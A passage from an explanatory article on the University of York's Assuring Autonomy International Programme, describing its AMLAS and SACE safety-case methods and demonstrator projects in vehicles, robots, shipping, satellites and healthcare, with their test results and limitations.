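# The demonstrator projects of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, 2018 to 2026

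## The programme, its methods and the 26 projects it funded

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) was a research programme on the safety of robots and other autonomous systems, meaning machines and software that act without a person directing each step. It ran at the University of York, in England, from 2018 to 2023. Lloyd's Register Foundation, an international charity concerned with engineering safety, supplied most of the £12m budget and the university supplied the rest. The programme supported 26 demonstrator projects, which made up a large part of its work. In each project, universities, companies or public bodies worked out how to show that a particular autonomous system or use, such as a hospital robot or a self-driving car, was safe.

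This activity is generally called safety assurance, which means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It overlaps with making the system safe, but an engineer may build a harmless robot and still have no evidence to show a regulator that it is safe.

### Why the programme began

In October 2016 the Foundation published a foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems. According to the University of York's (2017) announcement of the programme, the review concluded that assurance and regulation, and safety in particular, were "one of the biggest obstacles" to gaining the technology's benefits. The Foundation pledged £10m and the university £2m to the programme for an initial five years from January 2018. John McDermid, a York professor of systems and software safety engineering, became its director.

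Part of the trouble was that some of the organisations developing the technology knew little about established safety engineering. But established safety engineering also had gaps, which Tim Kelly, a York professor on the programme team, described in a September 2018 talk, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* (Kelly, 2018). He described an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. The middle two depend heavily on artificial intelligence, and the older methods are not enough for them. Safety engineers have traditionally looked for failures, such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor. But a self-driving car can hit a cyclist even when every part works, because its software mistook the cyclist for something else. Engineers therefore have to assure normal functions as well as guard against breakdowns.

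Kelly also asked how anyone can see enough of what a system has learnt to judge its safety, and whether a safety argument made before launch still holds if the system keeps learning in service, or whether somebody must keep remaking it. Another open question was what level of risk should count as acceptable. According to Kelly, many of the technical problems had no known solution, and the programme had neither the money nor the expertise to solve them alone.

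### How York chose the projects

The programme planned to work "bottom up", in Kelly's phrase. York would support real prototypes and deployments, then draw general guidance from them. By September 2018 it had agreed the first five projects and was finalising the contracts.

An open call was already under way. McDermid had announced it at the programme's launch on 5 July, with awards of £100,000 to £500,000 for up to ten projects, according to the University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018) on the event. Applicants could come from anywhere in the world. The University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018) of the following day set out six conditions for success. A project had to:

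- address a critical barrier to assurance and regulation;
- propose new work that people could evaluate during the project and afterwards;
- build on existing work to produce a system, part of a system or technology fit for trials;
- include possible ways of assuring or regulating the technology;
- produce results relevant to other sectors and technologies;
- involve the regulatory community.

Because of the third condition, applicants brought systems that already largely existed, and the award paid for getting them to trial and showing that they were safe. The last condition mattered because regulators have little reason to accept a new kind of safety argument if they first see it when they are asked for approval.

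Kelly's list of "critical barriers" had fourteen entries: adaptation, bounding behaviour (keeping a system within known limits), cross-domain usage, explanations, handover between machine and person, human-robot interaction, incident and accident investigation, monitoring, risk acceptance, the role of simulation, systems of systems, the training and testing of AI, validation, and verification. Several projects correspond closely to one of these, as their titles suggest. SafeSCAD studied how a self-driving car hands control back to its driver, and SAX studied how a vehicle could explain its own decisions.

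York wanted the projects to produce material that others could use. Their results were to go into the Body of Knowledge, the programme's free online collection of assurance guidance. York organised it around objectives such as defining how a system must behave to be safe, controlling unsafe behaviour, and gaining approval to operate. Each project that won support in 2019 had to address at least one objective. The aim of producing reusable material was somewhat at odds with having each project study one machine in one setting, because evidence about a robot arm in one factory does not obviously apply to a ship. Kelly had named cross-domain usage as a separate unsolved barrier.

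### What a safety case is

Safety assurance usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For an imaginary robot cart that carries linen along hospital corridors, the top claim is that the cart is acceptably safe in those corridors. Claims about each hazard support the top claim, including one that the cart will not run into people.

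Suppose the cart travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It covers 0.5 metres while reacting and another 0.5 metres while braking, so it needs 1 metre to stop. If its camera reliably detects people 3 metres away, the cart can stop with 2 metres to spare. Brake tests with a full load and trials of the camera would provide the evidence.

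A sceptical assessor can now challenge a specific point in the argument. On a wet floor the brakes might be half as strong, which would lengthen the stopping distance to 1.5 metres, but the claim would still hold. However far the camera can see, though, the cart could hit a nurse who steps out of a doorway 0.7 metres ahead. The designers might halve the cart's speed near doors, which cuts the stopping distance to under 0.4 metres, and add that rule and its tests to the case. Much of the value of a safety case lies in this kind of exchange, because it makes assumptions visible.

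The weakest part of the argument in the example is the word "reliably". Braking follows simple physics, but the camera's person-detector is probably a neural network, a program that has learnt from example images and that nobody can check by reading its rules. York's first published method deals with that part of the argument.

### AMLAS, for the machine-learned part

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. York researchers led by Richard Hawkins published it in 2021. It has six stages, and each produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

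1. Safety assurance scoping produces a description of the component, its role in the larger system and the safety requirements that fall on it. For the cart, one requirement would be to detect any person within 3 metres ahead.
2. Safety requirements assurance turns those into requirements that a team can test on a model, covering performance (how often it must be right) and robustness (in what light, for people in what postures, in wheelchairs or on crutches).
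3. Data management produces a specification of the data needed and three separate data sets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. Model learning produces the trained model, a log of the choices behind it and the results of the developers' tests.
5. Model verification produces test results on data that the developers have not used, from people with some independence from them.
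6. Model deployment produces evidence that the model still meets its requirements once it is running inside the whole system, together with a record of its errors and of how the system copes with them.

A team can return to an earlier stage when a later one goes badly. If the detector misses people in wheelchairs at stage five, the cause may be the stage-three data or a stage-two requirement that didn't mention wheelchairs.

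The second stage, which sets the safety requirements, is especially important because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the requirements were wrong. Turning "do not hit people" into a detection rate for single images takes judgement that no test can replace. AMLAS requires a team to write down and defend that judgement, but it doesn't specify the right rate.

### SACE, for the whole system

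AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the larger system as given. SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), an eight-stage method that York published in 2022, covers how to find them. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* presented SACE as the first method to define a detailed process for creating a safety case for autonomous systems.

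1. Operating context assurance produces a definition of what the system does and where: which corridors, at what hours, among which people.
2. Hazardous scenarios identification produces a list of situations in which the system's decisions or interactions could cause harm. This is a form of hazard analysis, the systematic search for the ways in which a system could do harm and for their causes.
3. Safe operating concept assurance produces a statement of how the system will stay safe in those situations, for example by slowing near doors.
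4. Safety requirements assurance breaks that concept down into requirements on the parts of the system.
5. Design assurance produces a design, with reasons to believe that it meets the requirements.
6. Hazardous failures management produces an account of what could go wrong within that design, and of the measures against it.
7. Out-of-context operation assurance produces a plan for the moments when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for, as when the cart rolls into a car park.
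8. Verification assurance produces the evidence that the finished system meets its safety requirements.

If the cart uses a learned detector, the requirements that SACE places on the detector are the starting point for AMLAS. The seventh stage of SACE is the most specific to autonomy. A human porter who had pushed the linen trolley into a car park by mistake would notice and turn round, but a robot would do so only if someone had foreseen the situation and given it a way to recognise where it was.

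### The portfolio

The table groups the projects as the University of York's *AAIP Demonstrators* does, and lists lead partners and countries where York or the partners have named them.

| Sector | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Health and social care | 11 | ALMI, robots for assisted living; SAFR, machine learning in healthcare; ASSIST, AI in ambulance response; Human factors in AI; Safety of the AI Clinician; Assistive robots in healthcare (Bristol Robotics Laboratory, UK); SAM, medication management (Derby Hospital, UK); Social credibility (University of Hertfordshire, UK); Autonomous incidents; TEA-DH, trustworthy assurance; HCE, human-centred explainability |
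| Automotive | 4 | SafeSCAD, shared control of a car (University of Virginia, US); ATM, automatic safety ratings (Australian National University, Australia); SAX, explaining a vehicle's decisions (University of Oxford, UK); TIGARS, gaps in engineering processes (Adelard, UK) |
| Maritime | 3 | BOAUT, boundaries of autonomy; ALADDIN, unmanned marine systems; Regulation and liability in autonomous shipping (Swansea University, UK) |
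| Manufacturing | 2 | CSI:Cobot, robots that share space with workers (University of Sheffield, UK); RECOLL, flexible manufacturing (Machining Centres Europe, Italy) |
| Aviation | 2 | SAFEMUV, remote inspection with drones; WIZARD, prototypes of automated air traffic control tools (probably NATS, UK) |
| Mining | 1 | ASUMI, drones for mine inspection |
| Space | 1 | ACTIONS, autonomy in space |
| Agriculture | 1 | MeSAPro, robots to support farming |
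| Quarrying | 1 | SUCCESS, construction machines that work together (Volvo Construction Equipment, Sweden) |

The entry for WIZARD is based on an inference. The University of York has reported that NATS, the British air traffic control company, joined the programme on a project, and WIZARD is the only project on the list that fits.

Health and social care accounted for 11 of the 26 projects, more than the next three sectors combined. Several of these projects concerned software that advises people, with no robot involved. Much of the risk then depends on what a clinician does with the advice, which a safety case covering only the software leaves out.

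The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* describes the projects as spread "across the world". The first ten allow a rough check because York named partners for all of them, five in Kelly's talk and five in the University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence* (2019). Four of the ten had a lead or first-named partner outside the UK, in Sweden, Italy, the United States and Australia, so at least four of the full 26 did. Counting leads misses some foreign involvement. TIGARS was led by Adelard, a British safety consultancy, but Kelly noted that it involved vehicles in Japan, and Adelard's *TIGARS* shows the team at Nagoya University. On this evidence the early programme was international, though its leads all came from rich countries and six of the ten were British.

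The projects had modest budgets. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* puts the portfolio at over £5.5m, or roughly £210,000 a project, less than half the £500,000 ceiling in the 2018 call. The five awards of 2019 averaged about £240,000, and one, the Hertfordshire project on social credibility, was only a feasibility study. The £5.5m may include partners' money, since the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure paid for part of TIGARS. A budget of this size can pay for a few researchers for a year or two and some trials, but it would not normally take a new product to regulatory approval. A project that ended without a system in service had therefore not necessarily failed.

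The two methods appeared too late for the portfolio to test them fully. York had chosen the first ten projects by July 2019, more than a year before AMLAS came out, so the early teams had to find or invent their own ways of arguing that their systems were safe. SACE followed in 2022, the year before the programme ended.

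## 2018 to 2022: new assurance techniques for road vehicles, ships and robots

The teams working on road vehicles, ships and robots mostly devised their own assurance techniques or adapted them from other branches of engineering. But several teams used the same one, probabilistic model checking, in which a program calculates how likely a modelled system is to reach a bad state.

### TIGARS and the self-driving golf cart

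TIGARS aimed to find where established safety engineering is inadequate for road vehicles with machine-learned parts. Adelard worked on the project with City, University of London, and three Japanese partners: Kanagawa University, Nagoya University and the Witz Corporation.

The team organised its work around Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a way of laying out a safety case that requires an explicit argument for why each piece of evidence is good enough for its claim. Bloomfield and Khlaaf (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, argued that the approach lets engineers explore new assurance methods faster. This is plausible, because a standard that prescribes particular tests helps little while nobody knows the right tests for a neural network.

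Road testing alone cannot show that self-driving cars are safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in a second volume of the same title, cited an estimate that this would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing fleets would take decades or centuries to drive that far. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulation, and TIGARS tested how far they can trust it.

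The test vehicle was a golf cart. Its speed control relied on YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a neural network that picks out people, vehicles and other objects in camera images. The cart combined YOLO's output with distances from a stereo camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The team tested the control system on a fully simulated road called ViViD and in a laboratory. In the laboratory, the real cart ran on rollers in front of panels with pictures of a person or a car. Because the room was small, the testers scaled down the distances at which the cart should slow or stop.

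Three faults appeared in the laboratory that had not appeared in simulation:

- The cart rarely recognised the car. YOLO often classified the whole panel as a "bed", probably because the picture sat in a large area of white. It also labelled a piece of test equipment a "fridge".
- A single bad reading could bring the cart to a halt. It sometimes judged an object at a fixed, safe distance to be too close and sent a brake command, after which it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.
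- The lidar, which was there to cover the camera's blind spot, failed to detect an obstacle in that blind spot or misjudged its distance.

The team had possible remedies for the first two. YOLO often had "car" as a lower-ranked answer, so the engineers could delete "bed" from its outputs. They could also print a road behind the car. Either change would make the test work, but wouldn't reveal how often the network might miss a real car against an odd background, such as snow. To prevent false stops, the team proposed that the cart should brake only after several brake signals in a row, which would also delay real stops. A cart that took ten readings a second and needed three brake signals in a row would brake 0.2 seconds later, after travelling an extra metre at 5 metres per second.

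The lidar fault is probably the most serious for a safety case. The lidar was the backup, but it added very little because it failed where the main sensor was also blind.

The simulation had missed these faults because the team was using it to test the control algorithm, and the faults came from how bought-in equipment behaved in real surroundings. In CAE terms, the simulated runs were evidence for a claim about the algorithm. The larger claim that the cart stops for cars would also need an argument that the simulated sensors behave like the real ones, and the laboratory tests undermined that argument.

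ViViD also ran slow, getting through about 57 seconds of driving in each minute. The lag varied from run to run, so the testers could not repeat a test exactly. If they changed the software and saw a different result, they could not be sure that the change had caused it.

The laboratory results also call for some caution, because some of the errors may have come from the scaled-down test setup. The cart's vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the distances in its specification but became erratic once the testers scaled everything down. The tests also took place early in development, when engineers expect to find faults.

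TIGARS published its guidance as short notes on topics such as resilience, security and the verification of machine learning. According to Adelard, the project also advised regulators and standards developers on a principles-based framework for autonomy, and on how to interpret existing standards in the meantime. This work was linked to revisions of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard on systems and software assurance. One part of the standard covers assurance cases, which include safety cases.

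### SafeSCAD: will the driver take over?

SafeSCAD (Safety of Shared Control in Autonomous Driving) dealt with Level 3 automation, in which a car drives itself but sometimes needs a person to take the wheel. The driver may be reading or texting when the request comes, and may respond late, badly or not at all. Researchers at the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and York wanted the car to estimate in advance how the driver would respond, and to issue alerts if a poor response was likely.

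In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020) tackled the prediction. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 to use a simple driving simulator with a gaming wheel and pedals in front of a 30-inch monitor, and later dropped three of them because of missing data. While the simulated car drove itself, participants chatted, used their phones, read articles on a tablet or did arithmetic. Each person went through 45 events. In 18, a tone correctly warned of a hazard about 13 seconds ahead, in 18 the alarm was false, and in nine there was a hazard but no alarm.

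Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked, and a wearable sensor recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with stress. The researchers added data from the car, the driver's current task, and questionnaire answers on stress and workload. From the ten seconds before each event, they trained neural networks to predict three things:

- intention, meaning whether the driver would take over at all;
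- time, in three bands: under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and longer;
- quality, also in three bands, based on how far the car moved sideways to avoid an obstacle.

DeepTake predicted takeover intention with 96% accuracy, time with 93% and quality with 83%. The best of six other machine-learning methods scored 92%, 73% and 82%. DeepTake's clear advantage was in predicting time, and it was barely ahead on quality. When the researchers divided takeover time into five bands instead of three, accuracy fell to 77%.

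Pakdamanian and colleagues reported about 2 million observations, which were sensor readings from only 765 events (17 people with 45 events each). They set aside 15% of the data for the final test, which would be around 115 events. With that few, an accuracy of 83% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the one-point lead on quality could easily be due to chance. The researchers warned that the simulator was crude and that they had no data from real roads.

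Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake, which matter to a safety engineer. If the network classes an attentive driver as inattentive, the result is an unnecessary alert, but classing an inattentive driver as attentive could be fatal. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) set out a control loop that would use DeepTake's predictions to choose alerts. A simulator trial of the whole system was still to come. The team then needed a way to design the alert controller, the software that decides when to warn the driver, so that it allowed for the network's mistakes.

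### DeepDECS: designing around the errors

*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a method, DeepDECS, which has three stages.

In the first, engineers run the network on test data and count its errors separately for inputs that pass certain automatic checks and inputs that fail them. One check is whether the network's confidence, after correction for overconfidence, is at least 80%. Another is whether the answer stays the same when the input changes very slightly. A network tends to be more accurate on inputs that pass.

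In the second stage, engineers model the system as a Markov chain, which is a list of possible states with the probability of moving from each one to the next. They first assume that perception is perfect. A program then adds the measured error rates, so that the modelled controller has access only to the network's answer and the results of the checks, not to the true situation.

In the third stage, a search program tries many controllers on the model. It discards those that break a safety limit and keeps those with the best trade-offs between aims such as safety and speed.

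*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a warehouse robot, a simpler case than the driver. The robot stops at waypoints, where a network predicts whether it is on course to collide with another moving machine, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. The table gives the network's results on 49,000 test cases with only the confidence check applied.

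| True situation | Confidence check | Network predicted "collision" | Network predicted "clear" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 | 93% |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 | 89% |
| Clear | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 | 95% |
| Clear | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 | 50% |

The network's "clear" predictions were wrong in 180 of 25,275 cases, or about 1 in 140, when they passed the check, and in about 1 in 25 when they failed it. "Collision" warnings that failed the check were false alarms three times out of four.

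The researchers assumed that another machine is nearby 80% of the time and that a quarter of those encounters are on a collision course. A robot that never waits would then collide on 20% of its trips between waypoints (0.8 × 0.25), above the team's limit of 10%. Suppose also that each wait lasts five seconds, after which the robot looks again and finds a new situation. If it waits whenever the network predicts a collision, the collision rate falls to about 2.8%, with an average waiting time of 2.3 seconds per trip. If it also waits after any "clear" prediction that failed the check, the collision rate falls to about 1.2%, but the average waiting time rises to 4 seconds.

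Both rules satisfy the limit, and the choice between them depends on how serious a collision would be. DeepDECS produces a range of such options, including controllers that make the robot wait only some of the time after a given answer. With the confidence check alone, there are four waiting probabilities to set. Trying each in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 combinations, few enough for a laptop to test them all.

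The network classed the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller could respond with a light, a sound, a vibration or any combination. Alerts reduce risk but annoy people, so the team scored risk and annoyance and set a maximum for each over a 45-minute trip. For comparison, they also designed controllers as if the network were always right. Even the predicted results of these controllers broke at least one of the limits, and the actual results differed from the predictions once the real error rates were applied. The DeepDECS controllers satisfied both limits. On the team's measure of distance from the best results possible with perfect perception, they scored 300 with no checks, 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both checks.

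This is good evidence that a designer should not ignore a network's error rates, but much weaker evidence that the alert system would keep a driver safe. The published result was a calculation on a model, and no drivers received the controller's alerts. The error rates came from the DeepTake study, so they describe a small group of young people at a desk simulator. Calinescu and colleagues said that their guarantees hold only if the test data represent the conditions of use, and gave the example of a vision system trained in summer that has to work in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) addresses this problem with a version of the method that measures the network's uncertainty again and builds a new controller when conditions change.

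DeepDECS would fit naturally into model deployment, the last stage of York's AMLAS method. But the two developed in parallel, and the 2022 DeepDECS paper does not use AMLAS, although AMLAS came out first.

### Robots that share space with people

CSI:Cobot, led by the University of Sheffield with York, applied a similar idea to a factory cell. A worker and a robot arm passed parts across a shared table, and the arm carried the parts to a spot welder. Traditional factories fence off such machines to keep people safe, but a fence here would have stopped the worker and the arm from sharing the table.

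The team started by analysing the cell for hazards, such as a worker reaching across the table while the arm was moving there, or walking up to the welder while it was running. For each hazard, the engineers listed possible responses, such as slowing the arm or stopping it. They put the hazards and responses into a probabilistic model, and software searched for the controller with the best balance between safety and lost production. They then checked that controller against formal safety requirements, turned it into working code and ran it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell.

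The resulting controller could detect a hazard, bring the cell to a safe state and, in some circumstances, resume work. The ability to resume matters because workers are tempted to disable a safety system that keeps halting production. However, a digital twin is a simulation, and work on the golf cart had shown how much can go wrong in moving from simulated sensors to real ones.

MeSAPro, at the University of Lincoln, dealt with farm robots, including one that treats crops with ultraviolet light to control disease. The light can injure eyes and skin. People are not supposed to be nearby during treatment, but someone may walk up. Under the team's rules, the lamps go off when anyone is within 7 metres, and the robot changes its behaviour again at 3.6 metres and 1.2 metres.

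The two shorter distances match the boundaries of "social" and "personal" space that the anthropologist Edward Hall proposed in the 1960s, which suggests that the team considered people's comfort as well as their safety. The rules are easy to state in a safety case and to test, but they leave little time to react. If a person walks at 1.4 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second, the gap between them shrinks from 7 metres to 3.6 in about 1.4 seconds, and to 1.2 metres a second later. The rules also depend on the robot detecting the person at 7 metres, which is hard if they are behind a row of plants.

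### ALADDIN: faults far out at sea

Underwater gliders are small robots that travel by changing their buoyancy and can spend months collecting ocean data with nobody nearby. They surface occasionally to send limited data by satellite. Pilots on shore check it for signs of trouble, such as a damaged wing or barnacle growth, but this becomes impractical as fleets grow.

The ALADDIN team, led by University College London, wanted software to do this checking. Faults are rare and varied, so there were too few examples to train a network to recognise each kind. The researchers instead trained a generative adversarial network on data from healthy gliders. In this type of network, one part learns to produce imitation data and another learns to tell it from real data. The trained system reproduces normal sensor readings well and abnormal ones badly, so a large difference between the actual and reproduced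 readings is a sign of a fault.

The team trained the system on data from two healthy deployments and tested it on nine others, some healthy and some with various faults, which covered different gliders, places and conditions. The system detected the anomalies. It also worked when the researchers reduced the amount of data, as a satellite link would require. This is a stronger test than a simulation because the data came from real missions. But nine deployments are too few to establish how often the system would miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and an operator would need both figures to decide how far to rely on it.

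### Six other projects

The remaining projects produced data, methods and legal analysis. In Oxford, the SAX team recorded drives in varied weather and terrain to help develop vehicles that can assess their surroundings and explain their actions. The Australian ATM team worked towards an "NCAP-like rating" for autonomous systems, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *ATM demonstrator project final report*. NCAP programmes give new cars star ratings for safety, so the aim was a score that buyers could compare without reading a safety case.

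SUCCESS, led by Volvo Construction Equipment, developed hazard analysis for quarry machines that work together and may be dangerous in combination even when each behaves correctly. ALMI looked at a home robot that helps a person with mild physical or cognitive impairments to prepare a meal.

The other two projects were maritime. BOAUT examined the limits of autonomy for ships, and lawyers at Swansea University studied how existing regulations and liability rules apply to remotely controlled and autonomous vessels. Much of shipping law assumes a master and crew on board, so an owner could have a convincing safety case for an uncrewed ship and still be unsure whether it may legally sail or who would be liable for a collision.

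## 2020 to 2023: testing AMLAS in healthcare and on a satellite

Most of the teams working on vehicles, ships and robots did not use York's methods. AMLAS, the six-stage method for machine-learned components, was tested mainly in healthcare and on a small satellite. The programme had already funded SAM, a study of drug infusion in intensive care, which raised a problem that AMLAS could not solve alone.

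### SAM: the ward around the pump

Intensive-care patients receive many drugs through infusion pumps, and staff often make mistakes when preparing and managing the doses. Pumps that adjust treatment themselves might prevent some of these mistakes. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the team studied the clinical system rather than the technology itself. It described four ways of using such pumps, with different levels of automation, and used these descriptions to explore people's views on risk, handover and accident investigation.

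The team combined three kinds of analysis. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method maps how everyday tasks depend on one another, to show how a variation in one, such as a late prescription, affects the others. In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, analysts look for mistakes that a person could make at each step of a task. The third was the SMART approach of NHS Digital, the body that then ran national IT systems for the health service in England. Such analyses can reveal hazards that a bench test of the pump would miss. For example, a pump might correctly raise a dose overnight, and a nurse starting work in the morning might raise it again without noticing the first increase.

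SAM made six recommendations. It said developers should consider how the technology affects patients and their relationship with clinicians, and should design for handovers and for variation in how people perform. Staff would need training to keep their core skills and understand the limits of AI, and new specialist AI roles might be needed. Regulators should promote existing good practice and set up an integrated safety framework.

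The remaining recommendation was that hazard analysis should cover the whole clinical pathway. AMLAS takes the larger system's safety requirements as given. If the analysis covered only the pump, nobody would write a requirement about the morning nurse, and a team could complete all six stages without noticing the omission.

York named four projects as users of AMLAS, but they used it in very different ways.

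| Project | Work related to AMLAS | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Set safety requirements and retrained a model | Comparison with past hospital records |
| SAFR | Reviewed all six stages with two manufacturers | Six hours of workshops |
| ASSIST | Started a safety case for an ambulance service | Interviews and observation |
| ACTIONS | Built a safety case using all six stages | Tests on satellite images and in a simulator |

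### The AI Clinician and dangerous doses

Sepsis is a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can cause harm, and experts disagree about the best doses.

In 2018 a team at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, software that suggests doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. It learnt from hospital records, receiving a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not.

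Yan Jia, a York researcher, applied AMLAS to the software and found that it contained no rules to stop it from recommending an obviously dangerous dose (University of York, *Rewards and reprimands*, 2022). Intensive-care doctors on the team then defined four kinds of unsafe decision. Festor, Jia and colleagues counted how often clinicians had made them in a set of American intensive-care records (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022). The table gives pressures in millimetres of mercury.

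| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure (below 55) | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure (above 95) | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Very low blood pressure, and low pressure in the veins near the heart | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

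The records contained 984,269 decisions by clinicians. They chose one of the unsafe actions in 21,489 of them, or 2.2%, and the original AI Clinician would have done so in 20,079. Festor and colleagues gave this as a 6% reduction, although it is closer to 7%. The original AI Clinician did better than the clinicians in three of the four situations. In the fourth (low pressure in both arteries and veins), the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

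The team then retrained the software with a penalty of 30 points for every unsafe decision. The number of unsafe decisions fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' figure but only about 6% below the original software's. For every 10,000 decisions, the retrained version would make about 26 fewer unsafe ones than clinicians.

The system still recommended an unsafe action almost 19,000 times, because the penalty made such actions less likely but did not rule them out. A separate rule could block those doses, but it would also block the occasional dose that a doctor had good reason to give.

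Such reasons also make the comparison with clinicians hard to interpret. Nearly three quarters of the clinicians' unsafe decisions involved leaving very low blood pressure untreated. They did this more often with patients who were less ill in other ways, so some may have decided that the low pressure was tolerable. Others were probably caring for dying patients, whom the team had tried to exclude but had not entirely removed from the data. Patients with some kinds of brain haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure. If the records leave out the reason for a decision, a sensible choice counts as an error and the software looks better by comparison.

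Past records also cannot show what would have happened if the patients had received the software's doses. A different dose at noon would change the patient's blood pressure at four o'clock, so the rest of the record would no longer apply. Festor and colleagues did not assess whether the decisions they called safe led to better outcomes. They estimated the overall value of the software's choices statistically, but warned that such estimates are unreliable when the data come from decisions the software did not make.

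The counts also came from the data the team had used for training, so they would not qualify as verification under AMLAS. They indicate how well the software learned the four rules, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform with new patients.

The project mainly tested the parts of AMLAS that deal with safety requirements and model learning. Festor and colleagues said they had not addressed field testing or data management, the latter of which they had covered in the 2018 work. The team later began to study deployment in a simulated intensive-care unit. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, 40 doctors of varying seniority took part, and the researchers looked at what led them to trust or question the software's advice. This was a sensible next step because a dangerous recommendation does no harm if the doctor rejects it.

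### SAFR: two manufacturers review the method

In the SAFR project, NHS Digital, the British Standards Institution and Human Factors Everywhere, a consultancy, examined whether AMLAS would suit companies that make medical software. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Laher, Brackstone and colleagues reported on three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One made software that helps radiologists look for breast cancer on mammograms. The other predicted which patients were likely to need unplanned care, so that its own staff could coach them to manage their health.

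Both companies understood the method and already did much of what it requires. They trained models on one set of data, tested them on another and kept records for regulators. But both tended to treat good performance figures as proof of safety, without using the dangers in the clinical pathway to set specific requirements for the model.

A model's overall detection rate can hide a danger to some patients. Suppose a model detects 95% of cancers in a group of 900 patients but only 60% in a group of 100. Its overall rate is 91.5%, which may meet a general target even though the smaller group is at serious risk. The workshops identified a need for AMLAS to explicitly require checks on patient groups.

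The companies also raised practical difficulties. The company that predicted unplanned care said that engineers might see safety work as a distraction from their main job, and that extra data for independent verification could be hard to find. One conclusion from the workshops was that software should keep most of the logs automatically.

The largest gap was in deployment. AMLAS gave most of the responsibility to the manufacturer, but a hospital that installs a mammogram reader has its own equipment, staff and patients. Laher and colleagues wanted the hospital to take a full part in fitting the software into its systems and clinical pathway, but AMLAS did not explicitly give it a role. English health IT standards already placed separate safety duties on manufacturers and on the organisations that use their products. AMLAS also had no stages after deployment, when a change in patients or equipment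 could make an accurate model unreliable.

Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS was appropriate for healthcare if it came with extra guidance for the sector. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* tells teams to consider human factors, such as automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), when they set safety requirements. The University of York's *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)* also describes work on "deployment patterns" to support organisations that deploy AI, and a case study on how AMLAS could help a product comply with regulations.

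The favourable verdict is based on only two manufacturers, and Laher and colleagues acknowledged that more might have raised other issues. Three of the review's six authors worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies or Health Navigator, which appear to be the two manufacturers. The workshops compared AMLAS with the companies' existing practices and did not take a product through all six stages. They are reasonable evidence that manufacturers can understand AMLAS and think they could use it, but not that using it makes a product safer.

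### ASSIST and the emergency calls

ASSIST dealt with people whose hearts stop outside hospital. Survival depends on somebody starting chest compressions within a few minutes, and every minute of delay cuts the chance of survival by 10%, according to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*. But call handlers fail to recognise at least a quarter of cases.

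The technology company Corti had developed software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the handler to signs of cardiac arrest. The Welsh Ambulance Service wanted to adapt it after a pilot in Copenhagen. Corti's *The NHS implements artificial intelligence to support emergency calls in Wales* cited research from Copenhagen suggesting that the software could cut undetected cases by more than 40%. If handlers in Wales miss 25 of every 100 cardiac arrests, a 40% cut would mean they recognise ten more. But the 40% figure comes from the vendor and from a city with a different language and different callers.

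In the study protocol, Sujan and colleagues (2022) aimed to explore what people in the ambulance service thought about the tool's safety and to develop a clinical safety case for it. The team first observed and interviewed staff to study the work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings among which handlers would use the software. It used the findings to set safety requirements for the whole clinical system. This followed the SAM project's advice on hazard analysis, and Mark Sujan, a human factors specialist, worked on both projects.

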